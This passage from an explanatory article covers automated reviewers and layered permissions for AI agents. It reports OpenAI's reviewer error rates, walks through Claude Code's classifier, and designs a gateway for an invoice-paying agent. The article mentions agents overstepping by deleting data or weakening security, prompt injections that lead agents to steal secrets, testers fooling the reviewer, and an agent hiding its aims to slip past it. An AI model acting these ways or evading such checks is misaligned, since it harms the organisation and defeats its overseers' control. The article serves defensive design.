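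Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, users would have faced 720 prompts.

OpenAI measured mistakes in both directions. On requests that users had approved, the reviewer agreed 99.1 per cent of the time. On artificial test cases it should have refused, the results were:

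| Type of case | Correctly refused | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes too far, for instance by deleting data or weakening security | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Injected instruction to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% | 0.7% |

When the injection test also included deleting and tampering with data, the reviewer refused only 90.2 per cent of cases. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to cases that the reviewer rated as not serious enough to refuse, and researchers often agreed with those ratings.

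The effect of these error rates depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. At the measured rates, the reviewer would catch about 90 of these and miss about 10. It would also refuse about 900 harmless requests, if every disagreement with a user was the reviewer's mistake. Roughly nine in ten refusals would then be false alarms. The reviewer may still be very useful to a programmer who can undo a mistake, but in an accounts department, ten unauthorised payments could cost more than the reviewer saves.

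OpenAI's figures don't show whether the reviewer is better than the people it replaces, because Trębacz and colleagues didn't give people the same dangerous cases. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands and that it offers no guarantee. An agent that is hiding its aims could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

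Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return, such as the text of a web page. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier also can't use tool results to check facts. If the accounts agent proposed a payment to account B-6012, the classifier would not see the supplier's record, which shows that the right account is A-2093. Anthropic lets a company's own software attach trusted facts to a result for the classifier to read, and the verified account number would be worth including.

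An automatic reviewer can consider more than the operation type. The classifier's default rules, for example, allow the agent to delete jobs it created earlier in the session but block it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began. If a user says a blocked action is acceptable, the approval must name what makes the action dangerous and normally applies only once. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

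### A layered design for the invoice

The accounts department can combine these elements so that mistakes by the agent matter less. Suppose it runs a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. The gateway holds the passwords and tokens, so the agent has no other way to reach the company's systems. When the finance manager approves the task, the gateway stores this grant:

```
role        permissions shared by the manager
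            and the invoice-payer role
operations  search invoices, read supplier records,
            create payments, send receipts
task        one invoice from supplier S-117, one payment,
            one receipt; ends at 18:00 today
effects     pay account A-2093 the registered total;
            send the receipt to the named colleague
```

The account number comes from the company's list of verified accounts and the total from its register of approved invoices, and the agent cannot change either.

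Suppose the company has 400 suppliers, and the invoice-payer role covers supplier records, payments and email without restricting which operations the agent can perform on them. The table shows what the agent could still do after the department adds each layer.

| Layer added | Supplier records | Payments | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | read and change all 400 | any number, amount and account | anything, to anyone |
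| Operation type | read all 400 | any number, amount and account | receipts and text, to anyone |
| Task | read one | one, of any amount, to any account | one receipt and text, to anyone |
| Effect | read one | one, of the registered total, to A-2093 | one receipt, to the colleague |

The role keeps the agent out of payroll, and the limit on operation types stops it from changing the supplier's bank details. Neither restriction depends on the details of this invoice, so an administrator can set both once. In MCP, the administrator would control the scopes the agent can obtain, and in Claude Code, a deny rule would remove the update tool.

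The task layer prevents the double payment because the gateway derives the payment's identifier from the supplier and invoice number, so a repeated request pays the supplier only if the first one did not go through. This layer also stops the agent from browsing the other 399 suppliers' records.

The effect layer stops a payment to an attacker's account and keeps the supplier file out of the email. The email tool accepts only a receipt's reference and sends that receipt with a standard message, so the agent cannot paste in the supplier's bank details. The colleague gets no personal covering note, which hardly matters for a receipt.

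The gateway blocks the corrected total of 4,830 euros until a colleague has confirmed it and updated the register. It returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can ask for that check. Such feedback is often useful. Codex, for example, found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its reviewer's refusals.

The payment and the receipt are both irreversible, so under AGAC's classes each requires a person's fresh approval. The manager's approval of the grant covers both because the grant specifies the exact account, total and recipient, so she sees one detailed prompt instead of one for every call. To preserve separation of duty, someone other than the manager must have approved the invoice in the register.

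The effect layer leaves the agent with the least authority, but the other layers are still needed because someone has to write a new grant for every invoice and may make a mistake. If a grant wrongly included the payroll file, the role would still block access to it. If it wrongly allowed a change to the supplier's record, the limit on operation types would still prevent the change. An administrator should maintain the roles and operation types while the manager approves the grants, so that a single error is unlikely to affect every layer.

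A department that uses Claude Code could write the task and effect checks as a hook instead of building a gateway, and use "don't ask" mode, which refuses anything nobody has approved in advance. It should leave the payment tool off the list of allowed tools, so that a payment runs only when the hook approves it. If the tool were on the list and the hook crashed, an unchecked payment might go through. The hook checks only calls made through Claude Code, so the payments server still needs its own checks on any other program that holds a valid token.
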